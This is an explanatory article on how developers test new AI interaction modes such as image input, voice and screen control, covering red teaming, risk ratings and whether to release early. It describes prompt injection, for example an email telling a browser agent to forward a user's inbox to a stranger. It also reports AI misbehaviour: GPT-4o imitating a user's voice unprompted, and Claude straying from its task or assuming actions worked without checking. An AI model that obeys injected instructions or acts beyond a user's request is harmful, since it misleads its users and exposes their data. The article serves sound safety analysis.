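# Testing new interaction modes for AI models while the models are still limited

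## What an interaction mode is and how one is tested before release

An interaction mode, also called a modality in technical writing, is a way for an AI model to receive input, give output or take actions. Most chat assistants started with typed text. Since 2023, developers have added other modes, including processing photographs, holding spoken conversations and operating a computer by moving the cursor and pressing keys. Developers released some of these modes while the models still failed at many ordinary tasks, and have defended the timing partly by arguing that problems found at that stage do less harm.

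A new mode can add an input, an output or a kind of action. GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023, added an input by letting people upload a picture and ask the language model GPT-4 about it. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, added an output because it could answer in speech. Screen control, which developers also call computer use, adds a kind of action, with the model reading screenshots and using the cursor and keyboard. The division is useful because a wrong description of a photograph, a reply in the wrong person's voice and a payment to the wrong account call for different tests. The categories overlap somewhat, since a model must be able to take in images to control a screen, and GPT-4o takes in speech as well as producing it.

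The base model is the underlying model to which a developer adds a mode. Sometimes the developer adds the mode through further training, as OpenAI did when it built Operator, a product that carries out tasks in a web browser, from GPT-4o. In other cases, the base model already has the ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), GPT-4 learned to handle images during its original training, so the 2023 release added public access to the mode more than the mode itself. (A system card is a developer's report on the tests and safeguards behind a release.)

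### Why a mode changes the risk

An interaction mode can make a system riskier without making the model smarter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched screen control in October 2024. In its announcement, *Developing a computer use model*, it described the mode as mainly "lowering the barrier to AI systems applying their existing cognitive skills", so it worried more about present-day harms than future ones.

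OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) breaks buying shoes online into steps: searching, going to the checkout and completing the purchase. A model limited to text can recommend the wrong pair, but the customer still has to visit the shop's page and will probably notice the mistake. A model that controls the screen can make the same mistake and buy the shoes. It knows no more about shoes than the text-only model, but there is no longer a person carrying out each step and checking the work, often unconsciously, along the way.

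New modes also create ways around protections that a developer built for text. A filter that searches typed requests for dangerous phrases misses the same phrases in a photograph, so OpenAI added software to GPT-4V that reads the words in an image and passes them to the filter. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports testers' separate concern that false information might persuade more people when a voice delivers it with feeling.

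Anthropic's "mainly" matters, however, because screen control did need one new skill. Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote about the launch, pointed out that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not give the coordinates of a point on a screenshot, and so could not reliably identify where to click. The skill is narrow, but without it the model could not use its existing ability to plan and write on the desktop. OpenAI went further about images, writing that new capabilities emerge from combining text and vision. Each mode therefore needs its own check of whether it only lets the model apply existing skills more widely.

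### One cycle of screen control

In screen control, the model operates the computer indirectly, through a loop with an ordinary program. The model sends a request, such as a click at a certain point, and the program performs the click and reports back. Anthropic's documentation for programmers, *Computer use tool*, gives the example of a person who asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop.

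The program captures the screen and sends the image to the model, which works out what is on the screen and what to do next, such as opening a web browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind Operator, describes a written chain of reasoning at this stage that draws on current and past screenshots and actions. To open the browser, the model gives the position of the browser's icon in pixels from the top left corner of the image, so (512, 742) is 512 pixels across and 742 down. The program clicks there, or types if the model has asked for keystrokes, and a new screenshot shows whether the browser opened. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting another action or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Operator also stops when it needs something from the user, such as login details.

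The position stage can fail even when the model reads the screen correctly, because programs often shrink a screenshot before sending it. If the scale factor is *s*, a point (*x*, *y*) on the screenshot lies at (*x*/*s*, *y*/*s*) on the real display. For a display of 1512 by 982 pixels, Anthropic's sample code gives an *s* of about 0.88, so a click at (512, 742) belongs at roughly (582, 843). A program that skips the division clicks 70 pixels too far left and about 100 too high, possibly on a different button. Any test of screen control therefore tests both the model and the program around it.

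The model can't see what happens on the screen between screenshots. Anthropic compared the effect to a flipbook in 2024 and warned that Claude could miss a notification that appeared only briefly. In its current documentation, Anthropic also says that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. Newer versions can also return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. This saves time, but a single batch can complete a multistep action, so a program that requires human approval for important steps has to request it before each action in the batch.

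### The tests and their vocabulary

A system card is roughly like the leaflet in a box of medicine. The developer writes it, though the GPT-4o card also includes assessments by outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research.

Many of the findings in these cards begin with red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail before others do. For Operator, OpenAI first had its own staff attack a version with no safeguards, which exposed the dangers of the unprotected system. The staff had instructions to step in before it could do real harm. The company then added a first set of safeguards and brought in outside testers from twenty countries, who looked for ways around them and exposed their weak points.

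Unlike red teaming, which is exploratory, a refusal test uses a fixed set of requests that the model should decline. Testers count how often it declines them. They also check for over-refusal, which is declining requests that the model should accept, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for both with recorded voices. The model should not name a celebrity from their voice in a random sentence, but if someone reads out "four score and seven years ago", it should say that the words are Abraham Lincoln's.

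In these documents, the attack that developers of screen control worry about most often is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the model reads are meant to divert it from the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives an example involving Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act inside a web browser. A user asks for draft replies to the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. An earlier Anthropic post, *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, compares the attack to phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks a person. With prompt injection, though, the user may never see the message that caused the harm.

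Testers summarize the results of such attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal under stated conditions. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and excluded attacks that the model never encountered. The resulting rate is not directly comparable to one based on a single attempt or one that includes every planted attack in the denominator.

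A safeguard is anything added to lower risk, such as training, a filter, a monitor, a confirmation step or a limit on access. One example is the page that asks a shopper to confirm an order. Some safeguards are detectors, which can be measured by their recall and precision. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are true. A smoke alarm that sounds in nine of ten fires has a recall of 90%. If it also goes off three times for burnt toast, nine of its twelve alarms are true, so its precision is 75%.

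Testers use dangerous-capability tests to assess the risk of severe harm. These tests measure whether a model could contribute to such harm, for example in biology, cyber attack or autonomous action. In one task, OpenAI had Operator work through a website that rents out computing hardware, up to the last step of payment. A model acting on its own would need the same skill to acquire machines to run on. A low score on such a task can mean that the testers did not try hard enough, so they also work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or training to bring out the most a model can do. A test becomes saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

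### Ratings for severe harm

Anthropic and OpenAI each assign ratings based on evidence about severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, uses AI Safety Levels, with higher levels requiring stronger safety and security measures. In October 2024, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its screen control, remained at Level 2, so it needed no additional measures. Levels 3 and 4 would apply to future models that presented catastrophic risks.

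Under the version of its Preparedness Framework that governed GPT-4o and Operator, OpenAI rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity; persuasion; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to copy itself out of the developer's control, improve itself or acquire resources. The highest of the four ratings became the overall rating. OpenAI could release a model only if its overall rating with safeguards in place was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

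A developer can reuse a base model's risk ratings for a product built on it. OpenAI applied GPT-4o's ratings for persuasion and cybersecurity to Operator and adapted tests only for biological threats and autonomy, where it thought screen control could plausibly make a difference. In 2023, it similarly reused GPT-4's assessments of several severe risks for GPT-4V because it judged that image input did not meaningfully alter the model's capabilities in those areas. Reusing ratings saves work, but the ratings are only as reliable as the developer's judgement that the new mode doesn't affect those risks.

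### Five cases

Most of the public evidence on testing new modes in limited models comes from five releases. The dates below come from the developers' documents, including Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, and from Willison's account of the launch of Claude computer use. GPT-4o is the only release with a starting date for outside red teaming. For the others, that column gives the latest point by which testing had begun.

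| Case | Mode | Base model | Start of testing | First release | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Image input | GPT-4 | By March 2023 | March 2023, pilot with Be My Eyes, which builds tools for blind people | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o voice | Speech input and output | GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | Limited alpha, by 8 August 2024 | After 8 August 2024 |
| Claude computer use | Screen control | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | By October 2024 | 22 October 2024, public beta for developers | August 2026 version of the tool, outside beta |
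| Operator | Screen control in a browser | GPT-4o | By January 2025 | 23 January 2025, Pro subscribers in the US | 11 March 2025, selected developers |
| Claude in Chrome | Screen control in a browser | Successive Claude models | By August 2025 | 26 August 2025, 1,000 subscribers | 18 December 2025, beta on all paid plans; 26 August 2026, general release |

These releases differed in who could use them, which their labels don't always make clear. Operator and Claude in Chrome both began as research previews, which are releases to a limited group meant partly to gather evidence about safety. Claude computer use went straight to a public beta open to developers. The "wider" release of Operator's model in March 2025 was another research preview, which let selected developers build the model into their own software.

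### Testing early and releasing early

Testing a mode early and releasing it early are separate decisions. A developer could give a weak model control of a screen and attack it in-house for a year without releasing it. Announcements tend not to distinguish the two. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was probably better to "introduce computer use now", while its models needed only Level 2 safeguards, so that it could start working on the safety problems before the stakes rose too high. "Introduce" covers both building the mode and offering it to the public, but much of the safety work can be done without a public release.

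An interaction mode can be released long after its model is trained. OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, gave the first outside users access in March 2023 and released the mode broadly that September. With GPT-4o, it released text output first and speech later. Outside testers worked on that model from early March to late June 2024.

Release provides evidence that internal tests cannot. Anthropic argued in 2025 that such tests could not reproduce the range of requests people make, the sites they visit or the forms that hostile content takes in practice. OpenAI's testing of Operator was also limited because the model could reach the live internet. The company advised outside testers against prompts that might cause real harm, and in some cases the testers built mock websites and inboxes instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' findings might not capture the worst cases, and cited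 this as a reason to start with a small group of users it could watch closely.

This is a good argument for a small, monitored release to people who understand the risks, but a weaker one for a public beta. Even a small release can affect people who never signed up, such as someone who receives an email the model sent to the wrong address. Developers also have reasons to release a mode that are unrelated to evidence. In its post announcing the Chrome pilot, Anthropic wrote that browser access would make Claude substantially more useful, and that the safety work was urgent because other browser agents were already emerging. Both reasons would apply equally to a far more capable model.

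## Deciding whether to introduce a mode while models are limited

Any developer considering a new mode faces a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also proposed remedies, which later writers have tended to neglect. One was to keep several technical options open so that nobody comes to depend on a single one.

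Releasing a mode early lets developers learn about it sooner. It can also reduce their control over the mode, because businesses start building on it as soon as they have it. Early release might still be worthwhile if the early failures are mild and teach developers something they could not have learned in private.

### Anthropic's argument in October 2024

Anthropic argued for early introduction in one short paragraph of the post that launched screen control. It was concerned that screen control might worsen the catastrophic risks of later models, so it thought starting at Level 2 was probably better than first adding the mode to a much more dangerous model.

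Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- The mode will arrive at some point, whatever this developer does now.
- It causes failures that tests of the text-only model don't reveal.
- A failure does more harm when the model is more capable.
- Lessons from early failures still apply to later models.

If all four conditions hold, developers should start while their models are limited. Anthropic was explicit only about the rising stakes. It assumed screen control would arrive, since it compared adding it now with adding it later and did not discuss leaving it out. It also gave no evidence that lessons from a weak model would help with a strong one.

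OpenAI has relied on a related idea, iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a system in steps and adjusts it after each one. OpenAI started Operator with a small group because testers might have missed the worst cases. That reason would also apply to a very capable model, perhaps more strongly. But it is a reason to release slowly, not to release early as Anthropic's argument recommends, and a developer can do either without the other.

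### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation illustrates how much later harm the lessons from an early release have to prevent, though nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose an early release causes *n1* failures, each of severity *s1*. Without these lessons, the mode would later cause *n2* failures, each of severity *s2*. The lessons prevent a share *r* of that later harm.

If the developer waits, total harm is *n2·s2*. If it releases early, total harm is *n1·s1* + (1 − *r*)·*n2·s2*. Early introduction therefore lowers total harm only if

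*n1·s1* < *r·n2·s2*

Dividing both sides by *n2·s2* gives the smallest share of later harm that the lessons must prevent. Here are some cases:

| Number of later failures | Severity of each later failure | Share of later harm that lessons must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Same as early | 50 times as severe | More than 2% |
| Same as early | 5 times as severe | More than 20% |
| Same as early | Equally severe | Early release cannot lower total harm |
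| 10 times as many | Equally severe | More than 10% |
| One-fifth as many | 5 times as severe | Early release cannot lower total harm |

The bottom row might describe a clumsy model that makes many small mistakes, followed by a reliable one that makes fewer but worse ones. At the other extreme, if later failures are 50 times as severe and just as common, even modest lessons justify the early harm. This is why the argument sounds persuasive when people are thinking of catastrophes.

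The calculation so far treats waiting as doing nothing, but a developer can test the mode privately while it waits. Let *r0* be the share of later harm that private testing alone would prevent, and let *r* now be the share that private testing and early release would prevent together. If private testing does no harm itself, which is not guaranteed for a system connected to the internet, the condition becomes

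*n1·s1* < (*r* − *r0*)·*n2·s2*

Suppose the numbers of failures are equal, the severity ratio is 50, and private testing would prevent 30% of later harm, while a public release would raise this to 31%. The release makes things worse, because it adds one percentage point and needs to add more than two to offset the harm it causes. In justifying a release, a developer can count only what it would not have learned from private testing alone.

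The sums leave out the benefits of using the mode. They also combine all harm regardless of who suffers it, even though a person who receives a misdirected email gains nothing from a later product being safer.

### Whether the mode would arrive anyway

Anthropic's account of how it built screen control supports the premise that this mode was coming. The company trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and found that the skill spread to other software surprisingly fast. Rivals were also working on screen control. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, Claude scored 14.9% and the next-best model of the same kind scored 7.7%, while people generally score 70 to 75%.

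The speed of that training is also a reason not to wait. If a little training lets a model apply its existing skills to a desktop, those skills can build up for years in models that have no way to use them there. The first developer to add screen control would then cause a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, and banks, email providers and ordinary users would first encounter the mode in a highly capable form. Introducing it earlier lets them adjust gradually, over several weaker models.

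Even if the mode would arrive anyway, a launch can make it arrive sooner or spread further by showing competitors that it works and that customers want it. A launch can also make risky use seem normal. Anthropic warned in its sample code for the beta that Claude would sometimes follow commands it found in content even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. Someone who ignores that warning for a year without trouble may be less careful with a stronger model.

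If early release increases later exposure to the mode by a share *a*, later harm becomes (1 + *a*)(1 − *r*)·*n2·s2*. Suppose the lessons prevent 10% of later harm but exposure also rises by 10%. Multiplying 1.1 by 0.9 gives 0.99, so later harm falls by only 1%, which is below the 2% threshold even when later failures are 50 times as severe. If exposure rises by 5% instead, later harm falls by 5.5% and early release is still worthwhile.

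The size of *a* depends on how close competitors already are. A company that releases a mode a month before its rivals probably changes little. Early investment may also use up the easy improvements, slowing progress later, when time to prepare is more valuable. Both points are plausible but hard to check. They are also convenient for a company that wants to launch, and if every company expects the others to release the mode regardless, they can start a race that might not have happened otherwise.

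A developer worried about a sudden jump could instead publish what its private tests found. Banks and email providers could start preparing from a good description of what the model can do and where it fails. They would learn less than they would from a live product, but the public would not yet have the tool.

### What private testing can find

Screen control causes failures that tests of written answers would not reveal. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude clicked a button that stopped a long screen recording, and they lost the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

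However, both incidents happened before the release, and Anthropic's staff had already identified prompt injection as a danger. These examples therefore support building and testing the mode, but they don't show that a public release was necessary. To justify release, a developer needs examples of failures that its own staff and hired testers could not have found.

Sherwood News' *Anthropic’s new Claude AI can control your computer* raised a version of this objection on launch day. It described Anthropic as defending a public release made before the company fully understood how people could misuse the tool. The article noted that Anthropic had kept the model off the internet during training for safety reasons, but allowed beta users to connect it. This suggests that any developer could add an intermediate step, in which staff use the mode for weeks on realistic copies of websites, and then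 on live ones, before customers do. It doesn't show that Anthropic skipped online tests, because training and testing are different stages.

Economists have studied the same choice for AI as a whole. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, distinguishes "learning by doing", where a technology's harm shows up only if people use it, from "lab learning", where tests can find the harm without anyone using it. He considers a regulator that knows a technology might be harmful and chooses how widely to allow it in each of two periods.

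Some invented numbers in Gans's formulas show why the distinction matters. Suppose a mode provides 1 unit of benefit in each of two equally important periods, with a 30% chance that it also does 5 units of damage in each period. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of 1 − (0.3 × 5), or −0.5, in the first period. If damage appears, the regulator withdraws the mode. Otherwise it continues, so the second period has an expected value of 0.7 × 1, or 0.7. The total is 0.2, so the release is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

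Suppose a laboratory could find the damage without a release. If it were certain to do so, waiting one period would avoid the initial loss and give an expected value of 0.7, compared with 0.2. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever the laboratory has more than about a 58% chance of detecting the damage.

The result also depends on being able to withdraw the mode. Otherwise, if the mode proved harmful, it would keep doing damage in the second period, and the expected total would fall from 0.2 to −1. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch off screen control in an afternoon, but it can't withdraw a competitor's imitation or quickly restore the old procedures of a business that has come to depend on the mode.

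Gans thinks laboratory learning works well where the link between tests and real use is stable, as with drugs or building codes, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Screen control involves both. Private tests can show quite well whether a model clicks the right button on a given page. The case for release should rest on questions that are much harder to simulate, such as how criminals will adapt their attacks after a launch, or how closely users will watch the screen after a month of successful purchases.

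Gans also finds that when a release is reversible, measures that reduce harm make learning by doing less valuable, because less harm remains for the lessons to prevent. For instance, a spending limit caps the loss from a wrong purchase, whatever led the model to make it. A developer that can set such a limit has less need to discover every possible cause by experience.

### How fast harm grows with capability

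The premise that failures become more harmful as models improve is easiest to defend for deliberate misuse. A weak model that controls a screen can send clumsy spam, while a strong one might carry out a whole cyber attack. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), an economic analysis, similarly assumes that the damage from a harmful technology is proportional to its productive capability, because misuse draws on the same abilities as useful work.

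Their main result is that society should adopt such a technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. As time passes without disaster, people can become more confident in its safety, and adoption can speed up. In one numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of proving disastrous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors that have adopted the technology can't then switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, it takes nearly 60, because a later disaster would be worse.

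This supports starting small, but it supports starting early less than it may seem to. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might help learning or increase risk. If learning depends only on time, nobody needs to release anything to find out whether it is dangerous. Gradual adoption limits the number of users who are stuck with the technology if it turns out to be dangerous.

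Everyday mistakes differ from misuse because their severity depends mainly on what the model has permission to do. If a model can send money from someone's bank account, a payment to the wrong person costs the same whether the model is weak or strong, though a stronger model might make the mistake less often. For failures like this, the severity ratio could be close to one, and only a large later increase in the number of users would justify early release.

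Permissions also let the developer reduce early harm directly, for example by introducing screen control on a machine with no saved passwords or by blocking financial sites. Acemoglu and Lensman propose something similar for whole industries, a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-risk sectors can adopt the technology freely while high-risk ones wait until a set date. The drawback is that the developer learns little about the uses it blocks, such as banking.

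### Whether lessons carry forward

Aviation provides the most encouraging precedent. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension Collingridge described is real but varies considerably between technologies. Civil aviation and nuclear power can fail disastrously in ways that are hard to calculate in advance, but operators come to understand severe failures better as they gain experience, including experience of minor failures. Introducing a mode early relies on the same kind of learning.

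The comparison is only partly reassuring. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that knowledge improves as people work with stable or standardised systems, and that gaps in it are especially serious after a major innovation. Aircraft of the same design fly for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Screen control also fits two of the article's categories of risks that societies find hard to manage, those that depend heavily on people's reactions and those from broad, loosely defined capabilities.

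On the other hand, AI shares one of aviation's advantages. A fairly small number of companies run the most capable models, so they can monitor use and pass on what they learn. This is easier than controlling a technology that has spread to millions of independent owners.

How well a lesson transfers to later models probably depends on how closely it is tied to the model it came from. A rule that the surrounding program must ask the user before making a purchase does not rely on how the model works, and neither does a good method for recording failures. But a filter trained on attacks that fooled one model may miss the attacks that fool the next. Developers should therefore be more confident that procedures will transfer than that measurements of a particular model's weaknesses will.

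A trial in which no harm appears can also be falsely reassuring. Gans, and Acemoglu and Lensman, treat the absence of harm as good news, which is reasonable if harm had a fair chance of appearing. Under Gans's formula, someone who starts with a 30% belief that a technology is harmful, and sees no harm in a trial that had a 90% chance of revealing it, should lower that belief to about 4%. If the trial had only a 10% chance of revealing the harm, the belief should fall only to about 28%. A trial of a limited model can resemble the second case, since the model may have done no serious damage only because it was unable to.

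This points to a tension in Anthropic's argument. The more capable later models are, the more harmful their failures could be, so early lessons need to prevent a smaller share of that harm to justify early release. But very capable models are also likely to fail in new ways, which reduces the share those lessons can prevent. Suppose lessons from a weak model would prevent 15% of the harm from failures five times as severe, but only 1% of the harm from failures 50 times as severe. With equal numbers of failures, the lessons would need to prevent 20% and 2% of the harm respectively, so early release isn't justified in either case. Even a large gap in severity doesn't justify early release unless some useful lessons still apply to the later models.

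### The developer's interest in releasing

The company that estimates these quantities usually also earns money from the release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) examines what happens when a developer bears only a small part of the harm its product causes. In this analysis, a more novel algorithm is more useful, but its effects on other people are harder to predict. The developer can sell it to everyone at once or test it first on a small group, and can withdraw it after seeing the results.

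Let *u* be the usefulness of the algorithm and *σ²* the uncertainty about its harm to others. If *N* households could use it, the developer prefers to test first only when *σ²* is greater than *u*, because it counts only the harm that falls on itself. Society is better off with a test whenever *σ²* is greater than *u*/(*N* + 1). For 1,000 households, the developer's threshold is 1,001 times society's. When *σ²* is below both thresholds or above both, the developer's choice is also best for society. Between the thresholds, the developer releases the algorithm to everyone, although testing first would be better for society.

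The same difference affects what happens after the trial. Within a range of moderate harm, the developer would keep selling a product that society would withdraw. Introducing a mode early can reveal a problem, but that warning prevents no harm if the mode is popular and the company leaves it running anyway.

Guerreiro and colleagues also compare possible rules. Requiring official approval before release is not enough, because developers still choose products that are too risky. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would solve the problem, but a company can't pay more than it has. When the law caps a company's payments at its revenue, combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome, provided testing is cheap. They use "beta testing" to mean measuring harm to other people, rather than the usual testing of whether customers like the product.

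They find that a planner acting for society would sometimes choose a more novel product than the developer would, because careful testing and the withdrawal of harmful products make it safer to try bolder ones. A developer can therefore be cautious about releasing a new mode and still be enthusiastic about building it.

Their ideal trial is as small as possible because they assume that a trial of any size reveals the full harm. That assumption is too optimistic for screen control, where a rare attack might not appear among a hundred users. A larger trial is more likely to find it, and they note that a more complicated version of their analysis could allow for this. Still, choosing the smallest release that can answer the question is a sensible starting point for developers. Anthropic's public beta in October 2024 was open to developers generally, and its argument about safeguard levels included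 no reason why the beta needed to be that large.

A company that wants revenue can still be right that early experience is useful for safety. But since the company benefits from a high estimate of *r* and a low estimate of *r0*, its argument would be more convincing if it wrote down both estimates before the launch, along with the questions it expected users to answer and the results that would make it withdraw the mode.

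### Introducing safeguards early instead

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need Level 3 protections, but it put them in place anyway, explaining that this allowed it to develop, test and refine them before they became necessary.

These protections are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Programs called classifiers check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons information. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers. To protect the weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because the files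 are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under these limits, which gives staff a chance to notice.

Both decisions were attempts to learn before the danger was serious, but adding a safeguard early mostly inconveniences people, while adding a mode early exposes them to its failures. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions and use moderately more computing power, and it said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. Because a safeguard's early failures are mild and the step is easy to reverse, the break-even calculation requires far less learning to justify it. Anthropic also expected daily operation to uncover problems it had not foreseen, which is the benefit people usually claim for an early release.

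This suggests that a developer introducing a mode would do better to start with the confirmation steps, monitors and access limits that a more capable model would need, see how they work in practice, and then widen access. The developer would still have to release the mode to learn how real attackers respond, but protections designed for a more serious threat would already be in place.

The May 2025 decision also shows how short the favourable period can be. All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under Level 2, but about seven months after launching screen control, the company could no longer be sure that Level 2 was enough for its newest model. Anthropic had roughly that long to apply any lessons from the beta to the next generation of safeguards. By August 2025, the reasons Anthropic gave for its Chrome pilot did not depend on the model being weak.

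## Listing the risks that the mode adds

A developer that has decided to build a new mode needs a list of the risks it adds. Some are easy to predict, such as an agent with a payment card buying the wrong shoes, but others are surprises. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI found that the model occasionally started imitating the user's voice without being asked. The company had already known that people might ask a speaking model to copy a voice for fraud.

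A list written entirely in advance would probably have missed this. Developers therefore start with open exploration, in which people use an unfinished version and note whatever looks wrong. They then sort the findings and turn the important ones into repeatable measurements.

### From exploration to measurement

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises this work with outside testers. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to examine, because they have seen early results and know what the developers expect the model to do. Ideally, each area starts with a question about what the risk is, who it might harm, and who or what would cause it. Outside testers then refine the questions or add new ones from their own fields. For example, medically trained testers of GPT-4V warned that the model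 could confuse the left and right sides of a patient's scan.

Testers record their input, the model's output, the type of problem and how serious they think it is. The developer then checks whether an existing policy covers the finding and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, someone has to write one or decide how the model should behave.

OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind about the imitated voice. The imitation was related to fraud, but nobody was trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI decided that the assistant should always use its preset voice, so any departure counted as a failure, whatever the cause. That rule is much easier to test than "do not impersonate people". The company built a detector for departures and tested it on other preset voices, on recordings in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on human speech.

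Developers can also turn a few findings into a large test. Outside testers of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, found gaps in its protections against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI gave their prompts to GPT-4 as examples, and GPT-4 wrote many more. Another program then checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. Such a test is cheap to repeat, unlike human red teaming, which is slow and expensive. However, the new prompts are variations on known problems, so a good score is weak evidence that the system has no undiscovered ones.

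OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. Testers started before the models had any safety training. OpenAI used their findings to separate the risks that needed work, including sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance on the model, from those where the models already followed its policies, including voice cloning and impersonation. Testers ran two more rounds as the safeguards improved. If OpenAI had reused its priorities from 2024, it might have put too much effort into impersonation and too little into emotional reliance, which the GPT-4o card had mostly left for further study.

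Exploration may also be easier while a model is limited. Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models improve, testers need more expertise to judge how risky an answer is. Most people can tell that an agent has ordered the wrong groceries, but far fewer can find the flaw in an expert-level laboratory plan.

### GPT-4o's four phases

More than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o from March to June 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI divided the work into four phases with 170 places in total, so some testers may have taken part in more than one phase.

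| Phase | Testers | Version | Input | Output | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | One message and one reply |
| 2 | 30 | With early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and multiple turns |
| 3 | 65 | With improved safeguards, including release candidates | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multiple turns |
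| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multiple turns in real time, in the iPhone app |

OpenAI did not report which problems testers found in each phase, but each phase's set-up limited what they could find. In the first phase, ten testers could speak to the model only once per conversation, so they could not learn whether it would give way after several minutes of persuasion. They also could not test how it would respond to a photograph and a spoken question together. Testers could do both in the second phase, and could also start looking for ways around the early safeguards.

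The third phase added image output and tested the improved safeguards. It also had more than twice as many testers, which makes rare failures more likely to be found. If a failure appears once in 1,000 conversations and each tester holds 20, a group of ten testers has about an 18% chance of seeing it, while a group of 65 has about a 73% chance.

In the first three phases, testers used an internal tool. In the fourth, they used the voice mode in OpenAI's phone app, so they could test the finished product in something like ordinary conditions. OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that the model's safety behaviour weakened when there was poor sound, background noise or an echo, and when someone interrupted it. Real-time use is the most natural way to find problems like these, although testers could find some of them with recordings.

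When developers leave realistic use until the end of testing, they have little time to fix the problems it uncovers. If they start with the finished product, safeguards can hide the model's underlying behaviour from the testers. Ahmad and colleagues write that very early versions can be awkward to use and less capable than the final model, and that the results may be out of date by the time of release. Developers therefore need evidence from both early and finished versions.

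### Sorting what Operator could do

Screen control needs a different kind of list, because the model can do harm without saying anything objectionable. For Operator, OpenAI separated tasks (what the user wants) from actions (the steps the model takes). It then sorted both by how much they could harm the user or anyone else and how easily someone could undo the result.

The separation is useful because a harmless task can include a risky action, such as entering a card number to buy a birthday present. A harmful task, such as compiling a private individual's personal details, may require only ordinary searches that don't look dangerous individually.

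Severity and reversibility are also worth judging separately. A buyer can usually return an £80 pair of shoes ordered by mistake, but an email to the wrong person, though free to send, can't be taken back once that person has read it. OpenAI required the model to ask before completing purchases, sending emails or deleting calendar events, and barred it from buying or selling shares. The user also had to watch the model work on sites such as email services, where a mistake could expose sensitive information.

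Sorting by type of action is inevitably crude. It puts an email about lunch in the same category as an email containing someone's medical records, and nobody will reverse a reversible action if nobody notices it. But the categories are useful for testing. OpenAI used 20 categories of risky action to build a test of whether Operator asked for confirmation when it should.

OpenAI also found it useful to assume in turn that the user, the model or the website was at fault. For example, a payment might end up in a stranger's account because the user is committing fraud, because the model misread the account number, or because a web page contained instructions to send the money there. The damage could be identical, but a refusal test would address only the fraud. Testers would need to count mistakes on ordinary tasks to measure misreading, and test for prompt injection to cover the malicious web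 page.

The assumption about fault also shows where a safeguard will fail. If the model asks the user to confirm a payment before sending it, an honest user may catch a misread number or a hostile instruction, but a fraudster will confirm it.

Only OpenAI's own safety, security and product staff tested Operator without safeguards. This was a sensible precaution for a model on the live internet, but it meant that no outside testers examined the unprotected model. The outside testers also used mock websites and inboxes to avoid causing real harm, which further limited their testing.

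A mock bank can show that a model is willing to make a bad transfer, but not what happens after a real recipient replies, another company's software reacts, or the model tries to repair its mistake and makes it worse. Mock sites also include only the situations that testers thought of. They can exaggerate risks too, since a real bank might block the transfer. Developers should treat these results as evidence of particular weaknesses and be wary of using them to estimate the worst possible outcome.

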